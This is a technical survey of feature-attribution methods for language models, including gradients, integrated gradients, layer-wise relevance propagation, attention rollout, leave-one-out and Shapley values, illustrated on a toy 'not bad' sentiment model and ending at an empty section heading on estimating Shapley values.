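# Attributing a language model's prediction to its input, and comparing attributions across models

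## What it means to explain one prediction by its input

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring the parts of its input. If a model labels a film review positive, an attribution method gives each word of the review a number representing how much it contributed to the label. Software usually displays these numbers as coloured highlights over the text. Developers use attributions mainly for debugging. In medical imaging, for example, such highlights helped researchers discover that classifiers had associated a disease with marks and tags that doctors had left on the images, as Bastings, Ebert and colleagues recount in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021).

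Different attribution methods often highlight different words for the same language model and input. Bastings and colleagues ran four common methods on one model and one sentence from a film review. The word "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from the fourth. A developer who suspected that the model had learnt to associate named people with a label could not have told from these scores whether the example confirmed the suspicion. Some disagreement is harmless because two methods may define importance differently, but most inventors of these methods claim to show what the model relied on, and those claims cannot all be right when the methods disagree.

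### From text to a score

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens and gives each token an index in a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which has 36 tokens when split into characters and seven when split into words. Current models mostly use common word segments such as "cious" or "pre", and keep frequent words like "is" whole. The feature, meaning the unit that receives a score, is therefore often a fragment of a word, and the fragments' scores have to be added up or averaged before they can be compared with anything a person would mark. A feature can also be larger than a token, such as a word, a sentence or a whole source passage.

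Each token index selects an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learnt in training. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, usually add a second vector for the token's position, because otherwise the network would ignore the order of the tokens. The model then works only with vectors. This matters for attribution because an embedding, unlike a word, can be changed by a small amount. For example, we can shrink the embedding of "bad" by one per cent and observe how the output changes.

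At the other end of the network come the logits, one unbounded number for each possible answer. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_c is the logit of answer c, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In a model with two labels, where the logit of "negative" is fixed at 0, raising the logit of "positive" from 0 to 2 increases its probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising the logit from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. A word that adds 2 to the logit can therefore change the probability a lot or very little, depending on what the logit would be without it.

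A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines a transformer classifier using the simplest case, in which the network computes one probability and accepts the text if that probability is at least one half. A model that generates text computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that a classifier has a single output to explain, whereas each generated token is an output of one step and an input to the next, so "the output" can mean several things. A generative model can also be used as a classifier by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

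### Attribution, target score and baseline

The usual formal definition comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let F be a function that takes an input x = (x_1, …, x_n) and returns one number. An attribution of F at x, relative to a reference input x′, is a list of n numbers:

A(F, x, x′) = (φ_1, …, φ_n)

where φ_i is the contribution of feature x_i to F(x). The definition in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) leaves out the reference input and maps a model and an input directly to one score per feature. Both definitions fix the form of the answer, and neither fixes its content. Any rule that returns n numbers counts as an attribution method, including a rule that returns random ones.

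F has to return a single number, but a language model returns thousands, so the analyst must pick a target score, the number that the attribution explains. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses one entry of the probability vector. *Robust Explainability* (2021) allows either the logit or the probability of a class, and Nguyen adds losses and log-likelihoods. The choice matters because logits and probabilities change differently, and Bastings and colleagues count it among the settings that can significantly change how well a method performs.

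The target score can also specify what the prediction is being compared with. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example of a reading-comprehension model that answers "by train" when asked how a family will travel. The words in the passage that explain why it chose "by train" over "on foot" are different from those that explain why it chose "by train" over "by car". An ordinary highlight doesn't specify the alternative. To make a particular comparison, an analyst can use the difference between two logits as the target score.

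The baseline x′ is a reference input that stands for "no information". Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by analogy with how people assign blame, which is to compare an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For images they use a black picture. For text they suggest an all-zero embedding, and other researchers have tried the average embedding or the embedding of a special mask token. None of these text baselines clearly represents missing information. An all-zero embedding belongs to no word in the vocabulary, for example, and a row of mask tokens is itself an unusual text. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the target score at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attribution divides up the score itself rather than a difference between two scores. Some methods are described without a baseline, but any method that deletes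 or replaces words implicitly chooses one.

### Kinds of model

The network between embeddings and logits comes in several designs. Transformers use attention, which computes a weight for every token that a given token can access and mixes their vectors in those proportions. In an encoder model such as BERT, each token can access the whole text. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as strongest at text comprehension. A decoder model such as Llama blocks attention to later tokens, which lets it predict the next token from the preceding ones. In "not bad", a decoder can use "not" when it computes the vector for "bad", but not the reverse. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 process a source text in both directions and then generate a new text from left to right.

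Recurrent models, the best known of which is the LSTM, process one token at a time and keep a running summary of the text. A bidirectional LSTM does this from both ends of the text. Convolutional models slide a small window along the text and combine neighbouring tokens. State-space models such as Mamba also keep a running summary of fixed size, but their update rule is simple enough to compute for a whole sequence in parallel during training. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The experts are a component within a larger architecture. For example, OLMoE, which Nguyen uses for most of his experiments, is a decoder that contains experts.

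A model's design limits which attribution methods can be used on it. A plain LSTM, for example, has no attention weights, so methods that rely on them can't be applied. A method that only changes the input and records the output can run on all the models being compared, which makes it the natural candidate for comparing them, although the changed inputs may disrupt some models more than others.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

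In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores reflect what the model relied on.

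An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews for training sentiment classifiers, includes reviews that contain a rating such as "7 / 10". Bastings and colleagues report, citing Ross and colleagues among others, that BERT classifiers trained on this collection largely ignore the prose when such a rating is present. Suppose a review praises the "superb" acting and the "moving" ending and closes with "9 / 10". Almost any reader would accept a highlight on "superb" and "moving" as an explanation of a positive prediction. If the model based its prediction on the rating, however, that highlight is unfaithful, and a developer who trusted it would not learn that the model had ignored the prose.

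The same mistake does more harm in a courtroom. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, presumably worse than no explanation, because it gives the judge a reason to stop asking questions.

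Explanations that improve people's decisions don't necessarily describe how the model works either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the right predictions more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights by design have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

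Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but they can test faithfulness only indirectly. For a model trained on ordinary text, nobody has a list of the words it really used. People cannot supply that list because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, someone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. The correct label does not help either, since a faithful method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The most common tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measure how the prediction changes after removing the highlighted words and after keeping only those words, respectively. Other researchers have compared attributions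 with human reasoning, gradients or simpler substitute models, and according to Bastings and colleagues, these comparisons led to conflicting advice on which method to use.

A bad test result is also hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model, or either of these from side effects of altering the input. They instead relied on axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method ought to have. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) still call empirical evaluation a significant challenge, but they consider many of the axioms too restrictive.

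Jacovi and Goldberg identified the assumptions behind the existing tests. Some tests fault a method for explaining two models differently when the models always make the same predictions, which is only fair if such models must reason in the same way. Others rely on the assumption that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions on them. Tests that erase the highlighted words rely on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg expressly decline to endorse this last assumption. They expect every method to fail a strict test somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

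### Two words and one score

Words in a negated phrase do not affect a prediction independently. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a small encoder model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6%. In DistilBERT, "bad" had a negative effect on its own, while "not" and "bad" together had a positive effect. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) contains a similar case, a review that BERT classified as positive although most of its single words scored negative. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, explained an LSTM's positive prediction for "This is not bad." Their method gave positive scores to both "not" and "bad", because only the combination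 produced the prediction. So "bad" counts against the positive prediction in the DistilBERT explanation and for it in the LSTM explanation. Because both the models and the methods differ, these results alone do not show what caused the change of sign.

A toy model small enough to work out by hand removes the doubt about the model. Let a be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, let b do the same for "bad", and let the sentiment score be

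f(a, b) = −a − 2b + 4ab

| Words present | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "bad" | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each word alone makes the text more negative, "bad" twice as much as "not". Together they make it mildly positive, because the term 4ab is nonzero only when both are present. The target score is f, the features are the two words, and the natural baseline is the text with neither word, where the score is 0. An attribution that accounts for the whole change from the baseline has to divide 1 − 0 = 1 between "not" and "bad".

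We know this model's full formula, but it doesn't determine how to divide the final score of 1 between "not" and "bad". If each word receives the score it has alone, the two scores are −1 and −2, which sum to −3, and the 4 that belongs to the pair is still unassigned. One could give all of the 4 to "not" because it reverses "bad", split it evenly, or insist that "bad" must keep a negative score because it is a negative word.

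## Methods that read the model's gradients and internal signals

A developer who has a model's weights can trace the calculation from the target score back to the embeddings. The main tool is the gradient, the rate at which the target score changes as each number in an embedding changes. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, so every deep-learning library includes it. The software runs the model forwards to get the output (a forward pass), then works backwards to the embeddings (a backward pass), which yields the gradients for all tokens at once. These methods don't work on a closed model that returns only text.

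### The gradient and input times gradient

The simplest attribution uses the gradient itself as the score, φ_i = ∂F/∂x_i. For the toy model of "not bad", f(a, b) = −a − 2b + 4ab, the two derivatives are

∂f/∂a = −1 + 4b

∂f/∂b = −2 + 4a

With both words present, "not" scores 3 and "bad" scores 2. These numbers measure the effect of small changes. For example, weakening "not" from 1 to 0.99 lowers the sentiment score by 0.03.

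Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, φ_i = x_i × ∂F/∂x_i, and like the plain gradient it needs one backward pass. The idea comes from linear models, in which a coefficient times a feature's value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradient a natural analogue of that coefficient. Both features equal 1 in the toy model, so the scores are the same as the plain gradient's, 3 and 2. They sum to 5, but the sentiment score is only 1. The sum is too high because both derivatives contain the whole 4 from the term 4ab, so the method counts it twice (−1 − 2 + 4 + 4 = 5).

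The gradient can also be zero for a feature that contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen in a text classifier. If a review contains five words of praise and two would have been enough for a confident prediction, a small change to any one of them barely changes the probability.

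### From a vector to one score per token

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, each with its own derivative, so each token gets a vector of scores. Developers reduce this vector to one number by summing or averaging its coordinates, or by taking the norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose input times gradient gives one token the vector (3, −4) and another (−3, 4). The sums are −1 and 1, and the means are −0.5 and 0.5, but the norm is 5 for both because squaring removes the minus signs. With the norm, a word that counts strongly against the predicted label can therefore get the same highlight as a word that counts strongly for it.

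*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the norm of the plain gradient measures the largest change in the target score that a tiny shift of fixed length in the token's embedding can cause. That shift may not point towards any real word, so a large norm does not establish that replacing or deleting the word would change the score much.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the norm with the mean. They averaged several measures of quality, including agreement with human annotators and a masking test, into a score between 0 and 1. For a BERT classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, input times gradient scored 0.80 with the norm and 0.36 with the mean. They suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens.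 That can't be the whole reason, since the plain gradient did about equally well either way (0.78 and 0.77). The sum would have ranked the tokens in the same order as the mean, because the two differ only by a constant factor. Only the sum preserves an attribution that adds up to the target score, but the norm did better in these tests.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to fix both the double counting and the flat regions. The method averages the gradient over a range of inputs between the baseline x′ and the real input x:

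φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The model receives the baseline at α = 0, the input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. In the toy model, the baseline is the text with neither word, so a and b both equal α along the path. The derivative for "not" is then −1 + 4α, which averages 1, and the derivative for "bad" is −2 + 4α, which averages 0. The words' attributions are therefore 1 and 0, which sum to the sentiment score. Each word gets half of the pair's 4, added to the −1 or −2 it has alone. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so it averages ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1.

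The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) for any reasonably smooth function, a property called completeness. A complete attribution can still mislead a reader, who might see no highlight on "bad" and conclude that the model ignored it, when the word's effects of −2 and +2 cancelled out.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over n evenly spaced points, each of which needs its own gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number at between 20 and 300. Nguyen evaluates the gradient at the end of each step, and with that rule the toy model gives:

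| Steps | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| exact integral | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first row, input times gradient, is integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step. Developers can use the last column to check the calculation, which needs more steps if the scores don't sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the baseline. This check is less dependable in mixture-of-experts models because the router can switch experts along the path between the two.

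The baseline affects the scores as much as the steps do. If the baseline for "not bad" is just "bad", then b stays at 1 throughout, so "not" gets 3 and "bad" gets 0. A feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input always gets 0, even if the prediction depends on it.

Once the baseline is chosen, a straight line is only one of many paths from it to the input, and every smooth path gives complete attributions. Suppose "bad" enters more slowly than "not", with a = α and b = α². The scores become 1/3 for "not" and 2/3 for "bad", which still sum to 1 but reverse the ranking of the two words. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only one that always gives interchangeable features equal scores.

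### Keeping the path close to real words

For text, another problem is that points on the straight line between the all-zero vector and the embedding of a word such as "bad" generally don't correspond to any word. The model received no such vectors in training, so its gradients there may reveal little about how it processes text, yet they make up nearly the whole average.

Sanyal and Ren (2021) responded with Discretized Integrated Gradients, which bends the path so that its points lie close to the embeddings of real words. The model's inputs along the path are then more like those it was trained on. But the path now depends on the rule for choosing the words, and the example with α² shows how much a change of path can alter the scores.

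Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients (2023) moves one word at a time from its baseline to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. The model therefore always receives a nearly complete sentence, although the moving word still passes through vectors that belong to no word. Each word needs its own path, so longer texts take more computation. In the toy model, "not" moves from 0 to 1 while "bad" stays at 1, so the derivative for "not" is 3 along the whole path and its score is 3. By the same reasoning, "bad" gets 2. The two scores again sum to 5 rather than to the target score, so the method uses more realistic inputs but doesn't divide the target score between the words.

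### Explaining the whole distribution

All these methods explain one number, which for a generative model is usually the logit of one chosen token. A translation model may consider several next words nearly equally good, so explaining only one of them is somewhat arbitrary. Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes all use gradient norms but vary the number being explained. Semantic Scope uses the logit of one token, so it is the ordinary gradient norm. Temperature Scope uses the length of the model's final hidden vector, which controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens.

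Fisher Scope covers the whole distribution over next tokens. A plain gradient fails here because the KL divergence, the standard measure of the distance between two distributions, is at its minimum of 0 when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is 0 for every token. Fisher Scope instead finds the direction in which a small shift of the final hidden vector changes the distribution most, then measures how strongly each input token can shift the vector in that direction. This still takes only one backward pass.

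Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using one dataset of passages with a missing last word and one of German-English translations. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scored tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The best Scope significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won on translation with Gemma-3 4B. The Scopes had some advantage because the best of three was compared with the best of only two older methods. Some margins were small, such as an average fall of 1.32 against 1.28 for LLaMA-3.2 1B on the missing-word passages. Because every Scope is a norm, none can distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

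### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it passes back shares of the target score. The target logit is the total relevance at the top. At each layer, every unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj] × R_j

Here x_i is the value of unit i in the lower layer, w_ij is the weight connecting it to unit j in the layer above, and R is relevance. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Total relevance therefore stays constant from layer to layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used this principle to rank the attention heads of a translation model. Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions such as ReLU, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based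 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2, the same relevance of 6 splits into 18 and −12. Implementations limit this by adding a small constant to the denominator, so relevance is conserved only approximately.

Transformers cause a more serious problem, because the rule assumes that a layer adds up its inputs with fixed weights. In the toy model, the rule can assign −1 to the term −a, −2 to −2b and 4 to 4ab, but it can't divide the 4 between a and b, which both come from the input. Attention contains this kind of product, since it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, which carry the tokens' content, and the weights and vectors both depend on the text.

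Normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size, break conservation differently. Suppose a layer divides (3, 4) by its length of 5 to get (0.6, 0.8), and the target score is the first output, 0.6. Input times gradient assigns 0.384 to the first input and −0.384 to the second. These sum to 0 instead of 0.6 because scaling both inputs by the same factor also scales the length, which leaves the output unchanged.

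Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, repaired these steps with new rules. They treat the divisor in a normalisation layer as a constant, so in the example the first number receives the full 0.6 and the second receives 0. They give each factor in a product half of the relevance. In the toy model, "not" then gets −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" gets −2 + 2 = 0, the same scores as with integrated gradients. Softmax, which computes the attention weights, is harder to handle because it returns positive weights even when all its inputs are 0, so part of its output cannot come from any input. AttnLRP uses a linear approximation of softmax around the actual values. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, used the same approximation and found it stable, though it loses some relevance at each layer.

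LRP for transformers can be implemented as input times a modified gradient, the form that *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses. *AttnLRP* therefore needs about as much computation as one backward pass, far less than integrated gradients. Achtibat and colleagues report that it was more faithful than existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5.

The main theoretical objection is that LRP depends on how the network is written. The toy function can also be written as −a + b(4a − 2), which gives every input the same score as the original. When the same rules are applied to this version, "not" gets 1, "bad" gets 1 instead of 0, and the constant −2 gets −1. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to change when the function does not, because training can arrive at either version by chance. A defender of LRP can reply that an explanation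 should describe the calculation the network performs. The objection is therefore stronger when the goal is to explain the function than when it is to explain the mechanism.

LRP scores can also differ from the effect of removing a word. Removing "not" lowers the toy score by 3, from 1 to −2, but the AttnLRP rules give "not" a score of 1. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) addresses this mismatch. Researchers are still revising the LRP rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies the attribution of token positions as something earlier versions for transformers lacked. State-space models need their own rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid writing new rules for every architecture by running LRP over the graph of elementary operations that the software already records to compute gradients.

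### Sending the target backwards

Layer-wise Target Propagation starts from the fact that a token's logit is the dot product of the model's final hidden vector with a vector that the model stores for that token. Jantsch and colleagues carry the stored vector backwards through the layers, keeping the activations from the forward pass fixed, until they have a version t_i of it for every input position. The score of token i is then the dot product of its embedding with that version:

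φ_i = x_i · t_i

Each product again requires a choice about how to divide the credit. The method gives half to the content that attention moves and half to the signals that determine where it goes, and it splits credit in the feed-forward layers similarly. These proportions are a compromise, chosen after trying others. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, but it uses a lot of memory because it has to store all the activations.

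Jantsch and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing the top-scored tokens, then zeroing all the others, and combining the two results into one total. On film reviews, their method scored 30.2, compared with 11.9 for the next best method, last-layer attention, and 1.5 for a random ranking. The lead was much smaller on question answering, where their method scored 74.8 and average attention scored 72.4. The main comparison omits AttnLRP, the most closely related method, so it doesn't establish how much the new propagation scheme adds. The method's token scores also don't sum to the logit. On a measure of this shortfall, where 0 would be perfect, the method scored 0.73 and input times gradient scored 1.01.

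Integrated gradients beat input times gradient on all three datasets here, but Liu and colleagues found the reverse on LLaMA-3.2 3B. On the missing-word passages, zeroing the top tokens lowered the log-probability by 0.69 when they were ranked by integrated gradients and by 1.12 when they were ranked by input times gradient. Completeness evidently doesn't guarantee a better ranking of the tokens. The two groups used different models, datasets and measures, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

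### Attention weights and rollout

A developer can use attention weights as an attribution by reading them off after the forward pass, usually averaged over heads, with almost no extra computation. In each head, the weights at a given position are non-negative and sum to 1, so they can't show that "bad" counts against a positive label. They also don't account for the size of the vectors that the head mixes. A token with a weight of 0.9 adds little if its value vector is close to zero. In later layers, the vector at the position of "bad" already contains information from other words, so a high weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

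Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, deals with this mixing by following the weights through the layers. Each layer adds its attention output to the vector it received, so rollout averages the attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part carried over unchanged, and multiplies the results:

R = Ā_L × … × Ā_2 × Ā_1, where Ā = ½W + ½I

Take a decoder with two tokens, in which the second gives a weight of 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself at every layer. After averaging, the second token takes 0.3 from the first and 0.7 from itself. After two layers, the first token's share is 0.51 and the second's is 0.49. After 32 layers, the second token's share is 0.7³², about 0.00001, and the first token has almost all of the total. This would happen whatever the two words were, because the first token can attend only to itself and so keeps any share it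 receives. This drift may help explain why rollout scored a total of only 2.5 on factual completions in Jantsch and colleagues' tests, where a random ranking scored 8.6.

Researchers have had a well-known dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. Their best argument was that, for many texts, they could find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. If a review gets the same label whether the weight is on "superb" or on "the", it is hard to maintain that the model chose the label because it attended to "superb". They also found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words.

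Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, without changing the rest of the model. In a real model, trained parameters produce the attention weights along with the model's other computations. Showing that the weights are arbitrary would therefore require a trained model that produces the alternative weights across a whole dataset. When Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train such models, the weights could not differ as much from the originals as when they were changed by hand. They also found datasets on which uniform weights worked about as well as learnt ones. Attention contributes little to performance on those datasets, so a failed test there proves little. Finally, a second explanation refutes the first only if an explanation has to be unique.

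Their reply weakens the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that the weights are faithful. The dispute also concerned models with one attention layer, while a modern transformer has dozens. Jantsch and colleagues' results suggest that how useful the weights are depends on the task. Averaged attention nearly matched their method when one passage contained the answer to a question, but it performed much worse than their method on reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

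### Combining attention with other signals

Two recent methods use attention as one factor among several. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, explain BERT classifiers with the activations A at every layer, meaning the vectors that the layer computes for each token:

φ_i = Σ_ℓ α_i^ℓ × sum[ ∂F/∂A_i^ℓ ⊙ (A_i^ℓ − R_i^ℓ) ]

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and α_i^ℓ is the average attention to token i at layer ℓ. The change is in R, which serves as a baseline. Han and colleagues take R from real training texts that the classifier considers very unlikely to belong to the class in question, so subtracting it should remove what the review shares with texts of other classes. Using real texts avoids an all-zero baseline. In their tests, reference texts from the same class did worse. For the review "It is very slow.", which BERT classified as negative, the new method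 gave "slow" the highest score, while an earlier activation-based method missed the word.

Han and colleagues compute maps with 30 reference texts per class. They delete the top-scored tokens of each map one by one, keep only the maps whose deletions cause an unusually large fall in the predicted probability, and average those. On four review datasets, removing the averaged map's top-scored tokens first produced an average fall in probability 1.3 times that of the best competing methods. Part of this gain may come from the selection alone, because the method selects its maps by nearly the same criterion as this test, and the competing methods had no such selection. The selection also adds many forward passes to a method that would otherwise need little compute.

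Hessian-enhanced attribution adds second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score token i as

φ_i = M_i × (β S_i + γ K_i)

M_i is a form of attention rollout that also accounts for the size of the value vectors. S_i measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. K_i is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the token present and with it masked. The weights β and γ are both 0.5. All the terms are non-negative, so the score is again unsigned.

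They argue for using curvature because a gradient can be 0 even when a larger change in the input would alter the output. This is correct, but second derivatives don't always help. One of their examples is the function log(1 + e^z) at strongly negative z. At z = −10, the first and second derivatives are both about 0.00005. In the ReLU example of Sundararajan and colleagues, both derivatives are exactly 0. The masking term can detect such cases because it measures the effect of a large change.

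The curvature term also leaves out most interactions between words, because its formula uses only the second derivatives within one token's embedding. In the toy model, the second derivatives with respect to "not" alone and "bad" alone are both 0. The 4 that makes "not bad" positive is the mixed derivative with respect to both words, which the formula omits.

Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more time and memory than the alternatives, and for Llama-3.1-70B they computed second derivatives in only the last six layers. They report by far the best results on every model they tested, but their scores on one measure cast doubt on the figures. For this measure, they joined an irrelevant passage to one containing the answer to a question, then subtracted the share of attribution on the irrelevant passage from the share on the answer's evidence. The shares sum to 1, so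 no method can score above 1 by this definition, yet they report scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for their method.

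## Methods that change the input and watch the output

A developer who can only send text to a model and read its output can look for the words that affected the output by changing the text and sending it again. Each text sent is a query, and the number of queries mostly determines how much computation these methods need.

### Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, scores a word by how far the target score falls when that word is removed:

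φ_i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

A text of n words needs n + 1 queries, one for the full text and one for each copy with a word removed. In the toy model, "not bad" scores 1. Removing "not" leaves "bad", which scores −2, so "not" gets 1 − (−2) = 3. Removing "bad" leaves "not", which scores −1, so "bad" gets 1 − (−1) = 2. The two results sum to 5 rather than 1 because "not bad" scores 4 more than the sum of its words' separate scores, and that 4 counts toward both words.

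When two words carry the same information, leave-one-out gives them too little credit. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 1 if it contains "superb" or "moving" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so each word gets an attribution of 0. A developer would conclude that neither word mattered, although removing both lowers the score to 0. This is common because reviewers often repeat their verdict in several ways. Removing words in pairs would reveal the problem, but a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, and the test would still miss cases where three words carry the same information.

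### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to text, it starts from the baseline and adds the words one at a time, crediting each with the change it causes. A word's score is its average credit over all possible orders. "Not bad" has two:

| Order | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −1 | 2 |
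| "bad" first | 3 | −2 |
| average | 1 | 0 |

The averages sum to the target score of 1. In the other example, whichever of "superb" and "moving" comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages ½ and the blind spot disappears.

The general formula, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the basis of their SHAP methods, is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

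S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and F(S) is the target score when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only this one has all three properties they consider desirable, including completeness.

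The formula doesn't specify how to remove a word. Lundberg and Lee define F(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the words in S. Few models accept inputs with gaps, so software approximates this average, for instance by filling the gaps with values drawn independently of the remaining words. Filling the gap in "this movie was not ___" with words from other reviews will usually give a different output from leaving it empty. Two sets of Shapley values for the same prediction can therefore differ simply because the software removed words differently.

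### Why the toy scores match the gradient methods

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 3 and "bad" a score of 2, the same as input times gradient. The Shapley value gives them 1 and 0, the same as integrated gradients. Leave-one-out matches input times gradient because f is a straight line in either a or b when the other is fixed, so the slope at the full text gives the exact effect of removing a word.

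The second match occurs because both methods split the term 4ab equally between the two words. Integrated gradients averages 4α along the path, which gives each word 2. The Shapley value gives the whole 4 to whichever word is added second. Each word is second half the time, so each again gets 2. The two methods also agree for any function that only adds and multiplies features without multiplying a feature by itself, provided that each feature is 1 in the text and 0 in the baseline.

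A single square is enough to end it. For the function a²b with both features at 1, the four methods give:

| Method | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |
| input times gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When a can only be 0 or 1, a² equals a, so no removal method can distinguish a²b from ab. Gradient methods can distinguish them because they also use the function's behaviour between 0 and 1. Language models contain many softmax and normalisation steps, so there is no reason to expect the two families of methods to agree on them. Removal methods have the advantage of using only the model's outputs on actual texts, although a text with half its words missing may be out of distribution.

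### Estimating Shapley values

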